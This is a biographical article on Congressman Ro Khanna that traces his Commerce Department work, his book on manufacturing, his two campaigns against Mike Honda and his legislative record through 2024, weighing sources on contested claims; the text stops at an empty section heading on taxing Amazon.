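# Ro Khanna: from Commerce Department official to Silicon Valley congressman

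## Education, law practice and the Commerce Department, 1994–2012

Ro Khanna, a Democrat, has represented California's 17th congressional district (CA-17) in the US House of Representatives since January 2017. The district covers parts of Santa Clara and Alameda counties in Silicon Valley. Since January 2026 he has also been ranking member, the senior member of the minority party, on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party.

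Khanna finished high school in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, in 1994 and earned a BA in economics from the University of Chicago in 1998. As a student, he knocked on doors for Barack Obama's first Illinois Senate campaign in 1996, according to the Computer History Museum's *Ro Khanna*. He also interned for Vice President Al Gore's chief of staff and at the Carter Center. He received a JD from Yale Law School in 2001 and clerked for Morris Arnold, a federal appeals judge in Little Rock, Arkansas.

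### A first campaign and a law practice

Khanna first ran for Congress in 2004, at 27. He challenged Tom Lantos in the Democratic primary as an opponent of the Iraq war. Lantos had supported the war and had held a seat south of San Francisco since 1981. Matt Gonzalez, a San Francisco supervisor, endorsed Khanna. Lantos won 73.53% of the vote and Khanna 19.87%, or 17,107 votes, with a third candidate taking most of the rest.

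That same year he joined the law firm O'Melveny & Myers, where he stayed until 2009. Biographical accounts say he represented technology companies on intellectual property and trade secrets, which are confidential information such as designs, code and customer lists. Breaking Defense's *Who's Who in Defense* (2025) gives his specialty there as "trade and intellectual property", where "trade" almost certainly means trade secrets rather than tariffs and customs. Vidya Pradhan, in India Currents' *Manufacturing Optimism*, places him in the firm's antitrust and competition department. He also worked unpaid with the Mississippi Center for Justice on contractor fraud cases for victims of Hurricane Katrina. His work on international trade began with his next job, in government.

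After leaving government, Khanna worked from 2011 to 2014 at Wilson Sonsini Goodrich & Rosati, the largest law firm in Silicon Valley. He was "Of Counsel", a title that firms usually give to experienced lawyers who are neither partners nor junior associates. In 2012 he was on a pro bono team that filed a Supreme Court brief defending race-conscious admissions on behalf of 13 social scientists in *Fisher v. University of Texas*.

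### Domestic operations at Commerce

Obama appointed Khanna to the Commerce Department in August 2009. Rediff's *Indian American Gets Top Post in Department of Commerce* described Khanna as a protégé of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House. He had chaired an Indo-American council at the House Democrats' campaign committee, where he helped Pelosi shape the party's agenda on innovation and clean technology.

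His full title was Deputy Assistant Secretary for Domestic Operations, U.S. and Foreign Commercial Service. The Commercial Service is the part of the department's International Trade Administration that helps American companies sell abroad. A deputy assistant secretary is a mid-level political official who runs one portion of a bureau under an assistant secretary. The International Trade Administration's *U.S. and Foreign Commercial Service Senior Staff*, a staff list from August 2009, lists sixteen deputy assistant secretary posts, five of them vacant. Khanna was one of two deputies in the Commercial Service. The other, Karen Zens, ran international operations, and both reported to an acting assistant secretary. Obama later chose Suresh Kumar, a management consultant, as the permanent assistant secretary, as Rediff's *Obama Appoints Indian American to Key Admin Post* reported.

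The Commercial Service, an export promotion agency, had more than 100 Export Assistance Centers around the United States, which the International Trade Administration's *International Trade Update* (2009) advertised to companies as a source of export counseling. A small manufacturer that didn't know how to find a distributor in Chennai would start at one of these offices. Khanna was responsible for the service's domestic operations, so his work was largely managing this field network. His successor, Antwaun Griffin, had done similar work, coordinating policies and procedures for the Small Business Administration's 114 field offices, according to the International Trade Administration's *Antwaun Griffin*.

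Khanna had been in the job for five months when Obama, in his State of the Union address on January 27, 2010, called for the country to double its exports in five years. The International Trade Administration's *International Trade Update* (2010) presented the agency as the government's lead body for this effort. The same issue announced trade missions focused on clean energy. On a trade mission, officials take American companies abroad and introduce them to possible buyers, partners and local regulators, whom the companies would struggle to meet on their own.

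Khanna's campaign claims on the *Meet Ro* page of his website that during this period he "broke new ground organizing clean technology trade missions" and expanded the "Green Embassy" program, through which American clean technology companies could show their products in US embassies.

Commerce Department documents support part of the first claim. The International Trade Administration's *Energy Efficiency Trade Mission to India* (2009), a Federal Register notice, announced that Khanna would lead a mission to India from November 16 to 20, 2009. The U.S. Commercial Service (2009) invited companies to join him in New Delhi, Chennai and Mumbai on what would be his first official trip to India for the administration. Rediff's *Roe Khanna to lead US energy trade mission to India* (2009) reported that the Department of Energy and the US Agency for International Development were partners. These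 announcements, written about three months ahead, show what the department planned and whom it put in charge, but not how many companies went or whether any of them made sales.

The dates also only partly support the campaign's phrase "broke new ground". The Federal Register notice for the three-city India mission appeared on August 18, 2009, about ten days after Khanna took up his post. Federal agencies rarely plan such a mission that quickly, so the idea probably predated him. But the India trip was early. The administration's first cabinet-level business development mission, led by Commerce Secretary Gary Locke, took 24 clean energy businesses to China in May 2010, according to the International Trade Administration's *International Trade Update* (2010). Khanna was involved from the start in a policy that the whole department adopted, which is a respectable record for a deputy assistant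 secretary.

The campaign is the only source for the Green Embassy claim. The claim also doesn't quite fit Khanna's title, since the State Department runs embassies and Zens oversaw the Commercial Service's overseas work. Khanna could still have played a real part, because someone had to recruit the American companies whose products would go on display, and the domestic offices were the natural place to do that. It is unclear how much the program grew or how much of that growth was his doing.

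Khanna left the Commerce Department in August 2011. When he later ran for Congress, his opponent's campaign sent mailers alleging that he had resigned after missing performance targets. Francisco Sánchez, who had headed the International Trade Administration, disputed this. He recalled that Khanna was an energetic deputy who oversaw domestic trade work in about 100 cities and left after two years with a solid record. As Khanna's former boss, Sánchez was sympathetic to him but well placed to judge his work, and the figure of 100 cities matches the size of the field network.

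### *Entrepreneurial Nation*

Khanna drew on the travel for his book *Entrepreneurial Nation: Why Manufacturing Is Still Key to America's Future*, which McGraw Hill published in August 2012. He argued that the decline of American industry, a common theme of commentary at the time, was overstated. In a 2012 interview with the trade magazine IMPO, also titled *Entrepreneurial Nation*, he said that the United States and China each made about 20% of the world's goods, but that manufacturing made up only 10% of the American economy and nearly 40% of the Chinese one. By his figures, an American worker was nearly six times as productive as a Chinese worker.

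Khanna's main argument for why a rich country should care about factories was that design and production are hard to separate, so a country that stops making things gradually loses the ability to invent new ones. He also cited wages and the trade deficit, since manufactured goods made up almost 70% of world trade. Manufacturing employed nearly 12 million Americans, and in the book he put its weekly pay more than 20% above that of the service sector.

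His favorite evidence came from individual companies. Globe Manufacturing, a fourth-generation business, makes protective suits for firefighters and had the largest factory of its kind in the world. Khanna said Globe beat Chinese competitors that had cheaper labor by making a high-value product and customizing it for the buyer, so fire departments had more than price to compare. He drew a similar lesson from the aircraft industry in Wichita, Kansas, where he credited a regional partnership between government, companies and colleges with producing a skilled workforce.

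In KQED's *Ro Khanna* (2012), Khanna said that public investment in industry was an old and bipartisan American tradition. He cited Alexander Hamilton, Abraham Lincoln's land grants for colleges, Herbert Hoover's support for aviation, and Ronald Reagan's backing of the semiconductor consortium Sematech. He wanted more money for vocational education and community colleges, tax incentives for factories, and pressure on China to let its currency float. He also defended the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a federal program that helps small and mid-sized manufacturers improve their operations. Much of this reappeared in his later industrial policy. For example, the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Ranking Member Ro Khanna Announces Select Committee Heartland Tour* promoted an agenda that included 1,000 trade schools.

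Michel Baudin, a manufacturing consultant, gave the book a mixed review in *Ro Khanna's Entrepreneurial Nation* (2012). He liked the reporting, for which Khanna had met impressive people in steel, aeronautics and mining machinery, many of whom Baudin had never heard of. He also agreed that the federal government should have a manufacturing policy. But he found the analysis thin and complained that Khanna seemed to like every government program. His main example was the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, which Khanna had praised for not picking winners and losers. Baudin replied that it did pick them, among consultants, by subsidizing some firms to compete with others. As a consultant, Baudin had an obvious stake in that argument, but the point holds regardless.

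Baudin's objection about jobs is more damaging. He accused Khanna of confusing a strong manufacturing sector with one that employs a lot of people. Steel mills needed a tenth as many workers as they had forty years earlier, and Baudin expected the factories of the future to employ a small number of highly skilled people. Khanna's own productivity figures support this. If American workers produce six times as much as Chinese workers, a given amount of output needs far fewer of them, and the more productive they become, the harder it is for factories to bring large numbers of people into the middle class. The objection doesn't undermine Khanna's argument about invention. His argument about wages holds for the people who have the jobs, but it doesn't show how many of them there will be.

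Baudin thought it understandable that a book of success stories did not dwell on failures, but Khanna could hardly leave out Solyndra, a solar panel maker in Fremont, California, that went bankrupt in 2011 after receiving a federal loan guarantee. Republicans had made the company a standard example of government waste. Baudin noted that Khanna mentioned its lessons but said little about what they were. In interviews, Khanna said Solyndra failed because it had bet on a newer type of solar cell, Chinese producers then sold older silicon panels in the United States at unfairly low prices, and executives mismanaged the company. But if a foreign price cut can bankrupt a publicly backed company with better technology, the government needs a way to judge that risk before it lends. Khanna's reply, that a country has to take risks to lead, does not explain how the government should judge them.

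Khanna lectured in economics at Stanford University from 2012 to 2016. In 2012, Governor Jerry Brown appointed him to California's workforce board, where he chaired the committee on advanced manufacturing.

### Pete Stark's seat and the top-two primary

Khanna was also raising money to succeed Pete Stark, a Democrat in his twentieth term who represented the East Bay, in what was about to become the 15th district. He said he would wait for Stark to retire rather than run against him. On that basis he raised $1.2 million, with support from Brown, Pelosi and the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, among others. In the last quarter of 2011, only two House candidates in the country raised more than he did.

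Eric Swalwell, a young local Democrat, ran against Stark in 2012 rather than wait, and won. It was the first regular congressional election California held under its new election rules.

Under the older system, each party held its own primary. A Democrat who wanted to unseat a Democratic incumbent had to beat him in the Democratic primary, as Khanna had tried to do in 2004, and the loser was eliminated. In a heavily Democratic district, the winner was almost certain to defeat the Republican in November. In a top-two primary, candidates from all parties appear on one ballot, and every voter can choose among them. The two with the most votes advance to November, even if they belong to the same party.

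Under the new system, a challenger in a safe seat can come second in June and still have five months to campaign. He then faces a larger electorate that includes Republicans and independents with no candidate of their own. Calitics, a California political blog, observed in 2013 that the system made Republican voters far more important in heavily Democratic districts. That could hurt an incumbent whose support comes mainly from loyal Democrats.

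In his last race, Stark faced Swalwell and Christopher Pareja in June. Pareja was eliminated, leaving two Democrats for November. In the small part of the district that lies in Contra Costa County, Swalwell's share rose from 40% in June to 57.9% in November, according to Contra Costa County's *Fortney Pete Stark (D)*. That part accounted for only 26,131 votes, and the result across the whole district was closer. The county also counted 4,872 ballots, nearly one in six, with no valid vote in the contest. Some of those voters were probably Republicans who skipped the contest because both candidates were Democrats.

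Khanna now had a large campaign fund, but Swalwell, a Democrat four years younger than him, held the seat he had been waiting for. Roll Call's *Ex-Congressman Warned Khanna Against Challenging Honda* (2013) reported that Khanna considered running against Swalwell in 2014. He chose instead to challenge Mike Honda, the Democratic incumbent in the neighboring 17th district, and defeated him on the second attempt.

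## Two campaigns against Mike Honda, 2013–2016

Khanna announced his campaign against Honda on April 2, 2013. Statewide redistricting, which took effect with the 2012 election, had moved CA-17 north from Monterey Bay and the farmland around Salinas to Sunnyvale, Cupertino, Santa Clara, Milpitas, Newark, northern San Jose and part of Fremont. Apple, Intel, Yahoo and eBay had their headquarters in the new district, and Tesla made cars in Fremont. It was the first district on the US mainland with an Asian American majority. The Huffington Post (2014) reported that 44% of its voters were Democrats and 19% were Republicans, so more than a third belonged to neither party.

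Honda was 71 and had been in Congress since 2001. The US government had interned his Japanese American family during World War II. Before entering politics, he had worked as a teacher and school principal. He was a liberal with strong union support who campaigned on civil rights, public education and poverty. In 2012 he won by 48 percentage points, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Silicon Valley Rep. Michael Honda challenged by fellow Democrat* (2013). Obama and Pelosi endorsed him, and Vice President Joe Biden campaigned for him in Sunnyvale a year before the primary. Governor Brown eventually backed Honda too, although both he and Pelosi had helped Khanna when Khanna hoped to succeed Stark. Brown credited Honda with securing $900 million in federal money to extend the BART rail system to San Jose, according to KQED.

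### Why tech executives wanted someone else

Honda was not hostile to the tech industry. The Nation's *Silicon Valley Boosts a ‘Tech Groupie’ for Congress* listed his 2003 bill authorizing more than $3.7 billion for nanotechnology, his support for net neutrality and his opposition to the Stop Online Piracy Act, which many internet companies also opposed. Intel, Google, Oracle and Yahoo helped his campaign through their political action committees (PACs), which pool money to give to candidates or spend on elections.

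Many executives wanted a more vocal advocate. In a New York Times report that The Hindu reprinted, Ron Conway, one of the tech industry's best-known investors, said the industry was looking for people who would be "really, really outspoken for tech". Jeremy Bird, Obama's national field director in 2012 and by then an adviser to Khanna, told the Los Angeles Times that Khanna and Honda would probably vote the same way, but he wanted a representative who would connect what was happening in Silicon Valley to Washington. In WNYC's *How To Make A Congressman Sweat*, Bird added that nobody could be the congressman of Silicon Valley without the endorsement of its business leaders. This argument is circular because it treats the executives' preference as a reason for that preference.

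Honda and Khanna also had real differences on economic policy. Honda wanted to tax capital gains, the profits from selling assets such as shares, at the same rates as wages, while Khanna wanted to keep the lower rates. At the time, the top federal rate was 39.6% on wages and 20% on long-term gains, plus a 3.8% surtax on investment income, so the difference mattered a great deal to founders and investors whose wealth was in stock. Khanna also wanted to make it easier for companies to bring overseas profits home tax-free under certain conditions. He supported more H-1B visas, which employers use to hire skilled foreign workers, and the free trade agreement with South Korea, which Honda had opposed. None of the investors and executives backing Khanna would discuss these positions on the record with The Nation, so it is hard to know how much they influenced his backers.

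### The 2014 race

Khanna's team included several veterans of Obama's reelection campaign, among them Bird and Steve Spinner, one of Obama's top fundraisers. The Washington Post's *In Silicon Valley, tech titans try to replace a longtime Democratic congressman* named Marissa Mayer of Yahoo, Sheryl Sandberg of Facebook, Eric Schmidt of Google, the Napster founder Sean Parker and the investor Marc Andreessen among his backers. It also reported that many of Pelosi's donors supported him. By July 2013 Khanna had nearly $1.8 million on hand, and Honda had $375,000. Honda later nearly caught up in fundraising. By the end of October 2014 Khanna had raised $2.6 million and Honda $2.4 million, according to MapLight (2014), a group that tracks money in politics.

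The San Jose Mercury News, the San Francisco Chronicle, the Oakland Tribune and the Contra Costa Times endorsed Khanna. The Mercury News praised Honda's record but doubted his command of detail. According to WNYC's *Past And Future Collide In Silicon Valley Congressional Race*, Honda repeatedly mentioned a "Senator Connelly" in his interview with the paper, and the editors eventually worked out that he meant Mitch McConnell, the Senate Republican leader. The Chronicle, quoted in The American Bazaar, called its choice "not so much a repudiation of Honda" as a chance for an upgrade.

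In March 2014, before the June primary, Jeffrey Wald, a member of Alameda County's Republican committee, sued to remove two Republicans, Joel Vanlandingham and Vinesh Singh Rathore, from the ballot. He alleged that Khanna had recruited them to split the Republican vote and keep Vanila Singh, the Republican already in the race, out of second place. Honda was not a party to the suit, though his spokesman called the allegations "concerning". Judge Allen Sumner disqualified Rathore for having too few valid signatures and left Vanlandingham on the ballot. He also cleared Khanna of any part in recruiting the two candidates and dismissed the suit the day Wald filed it, according to Wadsworth's *Judge Knocks Republican off Ballot, Clears Ro Khanna*.

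The primary results suggest that Vanlandingham's candidacy did not change who finished second. Honda won 48.18% of the vote, and Khanna won 28.05%, with 25,384 votes. Singh and Vanlandingham together had 21,513 votes, so Khanna would still have finished ahead of Singh if every Vanlandingham voter had chosen her.

Newmyer (2014) observed in the Fortune article *Silicon Valley's congressional candidate flubs his beta test* that the result was a poor return on nearly $2.6 million of spending. Bird replied that a Honda poll a year earlier had shown the incumbent ahead by 57% to 5%. He expected the electorate to roughly double by November, with more young and independent voters. Khanna spent the fall courting independents and Republicans as well as Democrats. When KQED followed him door to door in West San Jose, he talked about schools because residents wanted to discuss schools and traffic rather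 than the federal budget or foreign policy.

In November Honda won by 69,561 votes to 64,847, a margin of 3.5 points. The electorate had grown by about half rather than doubling, but Bird was right that it would shift toward Khanna. If everyone who voted for Honda or Khanna in June chose the same candidate again, Khanna won about 60% of the remaining votes, which came from new voters and from people who had supported a Republican in June.

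### The industry's candidate?

Honda's allies at Democracy for America, a liberal group founded by the former presidential candidate Howard Dean, called Khanna a "Silicon Valley groupie" whose donors meant to buy the seat. The Nation made a subtler argument, describing Khanna as the industry's "$2.5 million man" and comparing his appeal to "culture fit", the tech recruiter's term for a candidate who seems like the people already at the company. On this view, Khanna was much closer than Honda to the people who owned the technology, though he understood it no better, and they could expect him to look after their interests as new issues came up.

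Khanna told the New York Times that he wore the label "as a badge of honour". He said he had a better understanding of the global economy and Silicon Valley's place in it. He told The Nation that Honda's knowledge of technology was "an inch deep" and that Honda would not know which programming language schools should teach. The second point is weak because members of Congress vote on money for computer classes but do not design them. Bird made a better defense by pointing to Khanna's time at Commerce and his interest in bringing manufacturing jobs back to the United States, neither of which was an obvious way to please software investors.

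The contributions support part of the charge. Of 220 individual donors in one filing, 27 were chief executives, four were chief financial officers and about 40 worked in investment, together roughly a third of the donors. But no single company dominated. MapLight linked $71,975 to Google, less than 3% of what Khanna had raised. Federal law bars corporations from giving to candidates and Khanna refused PAC money, so this must have come from individuals connected with Google.

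Khanna refused PAC money, but outside money still entered the race. In January 2014 he asked Honda to join him in a pledge against super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with a candidate. In August one of Khanna's donors formed a super PAC that collected nearly half a million dollars, as Newmyer (2014) reported in *Blackstone's top lobbyist finally found a Democrat he likes*. The lobbyist in the title, Wayne Berman, also gave to Khanna, who had promised to take nothing from federally registered lobbyists. Berman had not registered since 2012, so the donation did not technically break the promise.

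Honda ran a television advertisement attacking the "billionaires, right-wing activists" and corporate interests behind Khanna. The Mercury News called the ad misleading, because Peter Thiel was the only one of those billionaires who regularly funded right-wing causes, and hypocritical, because Honda himself took so much PAC money.

### The rematch

Khanna announced his second campaign in June 2015 and again took no money from PACs or corporations. His spokesman had told Newmyer in 2014 that the pledge on PACs dated from the launch of the first campaign, though it is sometimes treated as new to the 2016 race. Corporate donations were already illegal, so only refusing PAC money was a sacrifice, and his many wealthy individual supporters made it easier. People in the securities and investment industry gave him $480,500, in contributions of up to $2,700 each. Thiel, Schmidt, Mayer, Sandberg and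 Parker all supported him again.

Khanna's message changed more than his donors did. In 2014 he promised to cut through "ideological logjams" with a "pro-growth agenda", phrases that the liberal site Daily Kos quoted with scorn. He also sought and won the endorsement of San Jose's chamber of commerce. In 2016 he ran on moving the Democratic Party in a more progressive direction and endorsed Bernie Sanders for president. The change was partly one of emphasis, since he had opposed the Iraq war in 2004 and was already describing himself as a progressive to liberal reporters in 2014. Former President Jimmy Carter, at whose center Khanna had interned as a student, gave him a rare primary endorsement.

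In September 2014 the local news site San Jose Inside published emails in which Honda's chief of staff and campaign manager discussed whom to invite to an official State Department roundtable. They also discussed contributors and fundraising, which appeared to violate House rules, according to Roll Call's *Ethics Investigators Reviewing Mike Honda* (2015). The Office of Congressional Ethics, an independent body that screens allegations against members, investigated whether Honda and his staff had used official resources for his campaigns and found "substantial reason to believe" that they had, according to The Hill's *Watchdog*. When investigators showed Honda notes from a staff retreat, he said they were open to interpretation, "but it doesn't look good", according to Roll Call's *House Ethics Committee Extends Review of Mike Honda* (2015).

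Honda's lawyer, Herman (2015), replied that the office had found no conduct that merited further action. The House Ethics Committee, which decides such cases, extended its review in September 2015 and stressed in the *Statement of the Chairman and Ranking Member of the Committee on Ethics* (2015) that the extension did not imply any judgment. The committee never reached a judgment, and the Office of Congressional Conduct's list of past cases, *Investigations*, records that it lost jurisdiction, which happens when a member leaves the House.

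The investigators had also recommended dismissing an allegation that Honda's staff ran personal errands for him, but San Jose Inside's 2016 *Endorsement* of Khanna presented the errands as fact. The editors thought Khanna had been "too nice" in 2014 and approved of his more aggressive second campaign.

In June 2016 Khanna finished first in the primary, with 39.08% to Honda's 37.40%. Honda sued him on September 22, alleging that Khanna's campaign manager, Brian Parvizshahi, had kept access to Honda's donor files from a 2012 internship with a consultant and had opened them 44 times after joining Khanna's team. Khanna's campaign then emailed Honda's donors about the ethics inquiry, according to the complaint, and 16 of them alerted Honda's staff. Parvizshahi resigned. The Associated Press (2016) reported that Khanna denied ever having access to the files and called the timing "extraordinarily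 suspicious". Honda's campaign had discovered the breach in May, but its spokesman said it needed time to assess the extent. Khanna also argued in court that he had known some of the donors for years, according to San Jose Inside's *Khanna Calls Rep. Honda Lawsuit ‘Political Gamesmanship’*.

No court decided which campaign was right. Two weeks before the election, the campaigns signed a *Joint Stipulation* (2016) in federal court. Khanna's side agreed not to email anyone on a list of Honda's contributors from 2008 to 2014, and the two sides' lawyers agreed to exchange lists to look for overlapping names. The agreement contained no admission of liability and stated that the court had made no findings about Khanna's campaign. The parties had settled the whole case by January 31, 2017, according to presiding judge Davila's *Order to Show Cause* (2017).

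### Two different electorates

Khanna won in November 2016 by 142,262 votes to 90,919.

| Election | Khanna | Honda | All votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2014 | 25,384 (28.05%) | 43,607 (48.18%) | 90,504 |
| November 2014 | 64,847 (48.25%) | 69,561 (51.75%) | 134,408 |
| June 2016 | 52,059 (39.08%) | 49,823 (37.40%) | 133,212 |
| November 2016 | 142,262 (61.01%) | 90,919 (38.99%) | 233,181 |

Presidential elections bring out many people who skip midterms, and almost 99,000 more people voted in this contest in November 2016 than two years earlier. Khanna had lost in 2014 by 4,714 votes, so if everyone who voted then had voted the same way again, he would have needed just over 52% of the additional votes to win. To win by 22 points, as he did, he would have needed 78% of them, in a contest between two Democrats. Higher turnout could explain a narrow victory but is much less likely to explain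 one that large, so some people who voted for Honda in 2014 almost certainly switched.

The primaries show a similar shift. Counting only votes for the two men, Khanna's share rose 14 points, from 37% in June 2014 to 51% in June 2016, compared with a 13-point gain between the two November elections. So most of the shift had happened by June 2016, before Honda filed his suit over the donor files. But the June 2016 election was also a presidential primary and had a larger electorate than June 2014, so this comparison also can't fully separate the effect of new voters from that of voters changing their minds.

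The totals also can't show why anyone switched. Between the two races, Khanna became better known, moved his message to the left and gained Carter's support, while Honda came under investigation. Separating these effects would require surveys of the same voters in both elections.

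## Laws, committees and a book, 2017–2024

Khanna entered Congress in January 2017 with the help of some of the richest people in Silicon Valley. Within five months he joined Justice Democrats, a new group that wanted to reduce corporate influence on the Democratic Party and backed challengers to sitting Democrats. Voters in California's 17th district reelected him four times between 2018 and 2024, with 68% to 75% of the vote.

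### Sanders and the Democratic left

Khanna's alliance with Bernie Sanders, the Vermont senator and democratic socialist, dates from the 2016 presidential race, but accounts conflict on when he switched from Hillary Clinton. According to Talking Points Memo's *How Did Tech Billionaires’ Favorite Dem Become Bernie Sanders’ Co-Chair?*, Khanna was still publicly supporting Clinton on December 11, 2015. He had previously said he switched later that month, but he told the site it was March 2016. Steve Spinner, his campaign chairman, said he learned of the switch around the California primary in June. The date matters because backing Sanders in December would have been a gamble, while by June Clinton had all but won the nomination.

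Khanna said Sanders's focus on inequality appealed to him. He was also frustrated with superdelegates, the party officials who could support any candidate at the convention. As a challenger to an incumbent himself, he sympathized with outsiders. He used his first House floor speech to praise Sanders's proposal to allow drug imports from Canada. In June 2017 he became the first member of Congress to call for Sanders to run again.

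He was also the first to join Justice Democrats, in May 2017. The Intercept's *Will Freshman Congressman Ro Khanna Chart a New Course for Democrats* (2017) listed his support for Medicare for All, a tax on financial transactions and a ban on lobbyists' contributions to the Democratic National Committee. But he declined to join Sanders and Elizabeth Warren in criticizing Obama's paid speeches to Wall Street.

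Some of Khanna's progressive positions were new. In an April 2014 op-ed, he had attacked the House Progressive Caucus for a budget with "huge increases in domestic spending with huge tax increases". He later joined the caucus and admitted to Talking Points Memo that he had never read the budget. Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat from a neighboring district, said she did not remember him running as a progressive against Honda. But in 2014 he had also warned about inequality and supported a larger earned income tax credit, which tops up the pay of low-income workers.

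His endorsements caused him more trouble with colleagues than his policies did. He backed Cori Bush, a Missouri activist, without realizing that she was running against Lacy Clay, a senior member of the Congressional Black Caucus, then apologized and switched to Clay. In New York he endorsed Joe Crowley, a member of the House leadership, then also endorsed Crowley's challenger, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. A senior Democrat said Khanna risked looking "nothing but opportunistic". Khanna regretted how he had handled the Missouri race but did not regret endorsing both candidates in New York.

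Early in 2019 Sanders asked Khanna to co-chair his second presidential campaign, and Khanna accepted. Chuck Reed, a former mayor of San Jose and longtime supporter of Khanna, found it odd: "Sanders is not a capitalist. I think Ro Khanna is." Khanna agreed that he was a capitalist, but he calls his outlook progressive capitalism, which combines markets and enterprise with strong public investment and redistribution. He argued that new technology would create most future growth but also destroy jobs, so a country that wanted the growth needed Sanders's safety net for displaced workers.

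Khanna criticized Facebook's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp as monopolistic and founded a congressional antitrust caucus. Unlike some on the left, however, he opposed Warren's plan to break up the big technology companies. The Washington Examiner headlined an interview he gave as Sanders's co-chair *Rep. Ro Khanna likes some billionaires and supports the 'hipster antitrust' movement*. "Hipster antitrust" is a nickname for the view that regulators should consider how corporate power affects workers and smaller rivals as well as consumer prices.

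### Committee work

Khanna joined the Armed Services and Budget committees in 2017 and added Oversight in 2019. He was still on Budget in July 2020, according to a House hearing record, and he served on Agriculture in the following Congress. In 2023 he became the ranking member of the Armed Services subcommittee on cyber, information technologies and innovation. That year he also joined the new select committee on China, and he became its senior Democrat in 2026.

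His most visible committee work was on oil. From 2021 to 2023 he chaired the Oversight Committee's environment subcommittee, and on October 28, 2021, he and Carolyn Maloney, who chaired the full committee, held a hearing on whether oil companies had misled the public about climate change. The heads of ExxonMobil, Chevron, Shell and BP testified under oath, as did the heads of two trade groups, the American Petroleum Institute and the US Chamber of Commerce. A campaign biography of Khanna includes the two trade groups in its count of "six major fossil fuel companies".

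Khanna could point to an Exxon advertisement from as late as 2000, which said that scientists "have been unable to confirm" that burning fossil fuels causes climate change. Exxon's chief executive, Darren Woods, answered that the company's statements had reflected the science of their time. The committee later obtained internal company documents, but Congress passed no law as a result of the investigation.

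At the time of the hearing, Khanna criticized the companies for increasing production, but five months later, with gasoline prices rising, he called for more production. He presented this as a short-term measure alongside a "moonshot" in renewable energy. He also spent about a year in talks with Senator Joe Manchin, whose vote Democrats needed, over what became $369 billion of climate spending in the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022.

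Khanna worked with Sanders and several Republicans to end American support for the Saudi-led war in Yemen. In April 2019 the House gave final approval to a resolution directing the president to withdraw from the conflict. It was the first time both chambers had used the 1973 War Powers Resolution to direct a withdrawal. Trump vetoed it, and the Senate failed to override the veto.

### Two small laws

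Khanna's first bill to become law was the *Veterans Apprenticeship and Labor Opportunity Reform Act* (VALOR Act) of 2017. Veterans can use their federal education benefits during an apprenticeship only if a state agency has approved the program. An employer that ran the same program in ten states had to register with ten agencies, and some employers limited their programs or offered none. Under the act, the agency in the state where the program has its headquarters can approve it for every state where it runs.

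Khanna introduced the VALOR Act, a bill on veterans' apprenticeships, on October 4, 2017, and Trump signed it on November 21, according to ProPublica. In his testimony, *Legislative Hearing on Draft legislation* (2017), Khanna said he had spent a few months consulting employers, veterans' groups and the national association of state agencies. The bill Trump signed was Khanna's, and a colleague in the Congressional Record (2017) named him as its author, though a release from the Office of Senator Thom Tillis, *Tillis Legislation to Increase Veteran's Access to Apprenticeships Heads to President's Desk* (2017), credited the legislation to Tillis and Tom Cotton, the Republicans who introduced it in the Senate. The Office of Rep. Ro Khanna, in *Rep. Khanna’s Bipartisan VALOR Act Signed into Law* (2017), noted that no other freshman Democrat in either chamber had yet had a bill signed.

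The second law, the *21st Century Integrated Digital Experience Act*, or 21st Century IDEA, concerned government websites. Khanna sponsored it with John Ratcliffe, a Texas Republican, and Rob Portman led the bill in the Senate. Trump signed it on December 20, 2018. According to MeriTalk, new and redesigned federal sites had to work on phones, be accessible to people with disabilities, use secure connections and look consistent, with a 180-day deadline for the new standards. Agencies also had to review their existing sites, estimate the cost of modernizing the most important ones and put paper forms online.

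This law affects far more people than the VALOR Act does, since almost everyone eventually needs a federal form. It also depended more on the executive branch, and the White House budget office didn't publish detailed guidance for agencies until September 2023, nearly five years after the signing. Both laws are useful and narrow, and both passed because Khanna found problems that Republicans also wanted to fix.

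### From Endless Frontier to CHIPS and Science

Khanna's claim to credit for the CHIPS and Science Act, a much larger law, is harder to assess. His campaign biography says he "authored the Endless Frontier Act, which formed the basis for" that law. Biden signed it in August 2022 with Khanna on stage.

Khanna was one of four lead sponsors of the Endless Frontier Act in May 2020, along with Senators Chuck Schumer and Todd Young and Representative Mike Gallagher. The bill proposed $100 billion over five years for a new technology arm of the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of basic research outside medicine. It also proposed $10 billion for technology hubs around the country.

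A revised version became the core of a broader competition bill that the Senate passed in June 2021, when Schumer was majority leader and could bring it to a vote. The House Science Committee, on which Khanna did not serve, wrote its own NSF bill, and negotiators combined parts of both chambers' work. The final law created the technology arm, authorizing $20 billion for it rather than $100 billion, and kept $10 billion for the hubs.

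The semiconductor money originated in a different bill, the CHIPS for America Act, which Senators John Cornyn and Mark Warner and Representatives Michael McCaul and Doris Matsui introduced in June 2020. Congress approved its grant program in a defense bill that winter, and the 2022 law supplied the funds. Iowa Starting Line credited Khanna with "a central role" in the law and described its $53 billion for American chipmaking, but that money is the part of the law least connected to his bill.

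Khanna did contribute to the science part of the law. In December 2018, more than a year before Endless Frontier, he was already planning a multibillion-dollar grant program for technology institutes at universities far from the coasts. The hubs serve much the same purpose. But this part of the law mostly authorized spending, so Congress still had to approve the money each year, while the chip grants came with their funding. That made the provisions closest to Khanna's original idea the easiest for Congress to underfund. For 2024, the law authorized more than $15 billion for the NSF, and Congress provided about $9 billion.

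### The Internet Bill of Rights

In April 2018, Pelosi asked Khanna to draft an "Internet Bill of Rights" after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. He consulted technology executives, industry critics and academics, and published a list of principles that October. People would have a right to know what data a company held on them, to consent before the company collected or shared it, and to move it to a competing service. The list also included net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, endorsed the list.

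The consent rule would have required companies to get a user's permission before using personal data, an approach known as opt-in. Under the usual opt-out system, a company can use the data until the customer finds the right setting and objects. With opt-in, ignoring the request counts as refusing. That could be expensive for companies that sell targeted advertising, several of which had employees and offices in or near Khanna's district.

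Talking Points Memo judged that the proposals fell far short of recent European Union rules in creating new consumer rights. They were also principles rather than a bill, and included no enforcement agency or penalties. Pelosi's choice of a freshman annoyed senior members of the Energy and Commerce Committee, which handles privacy legislation and would need to support any bill. Khanna said he didn't care about "turf stuff". By the end of 2024 Congress had not passed a general privacy law.

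### Taxing Amazon for food stamps

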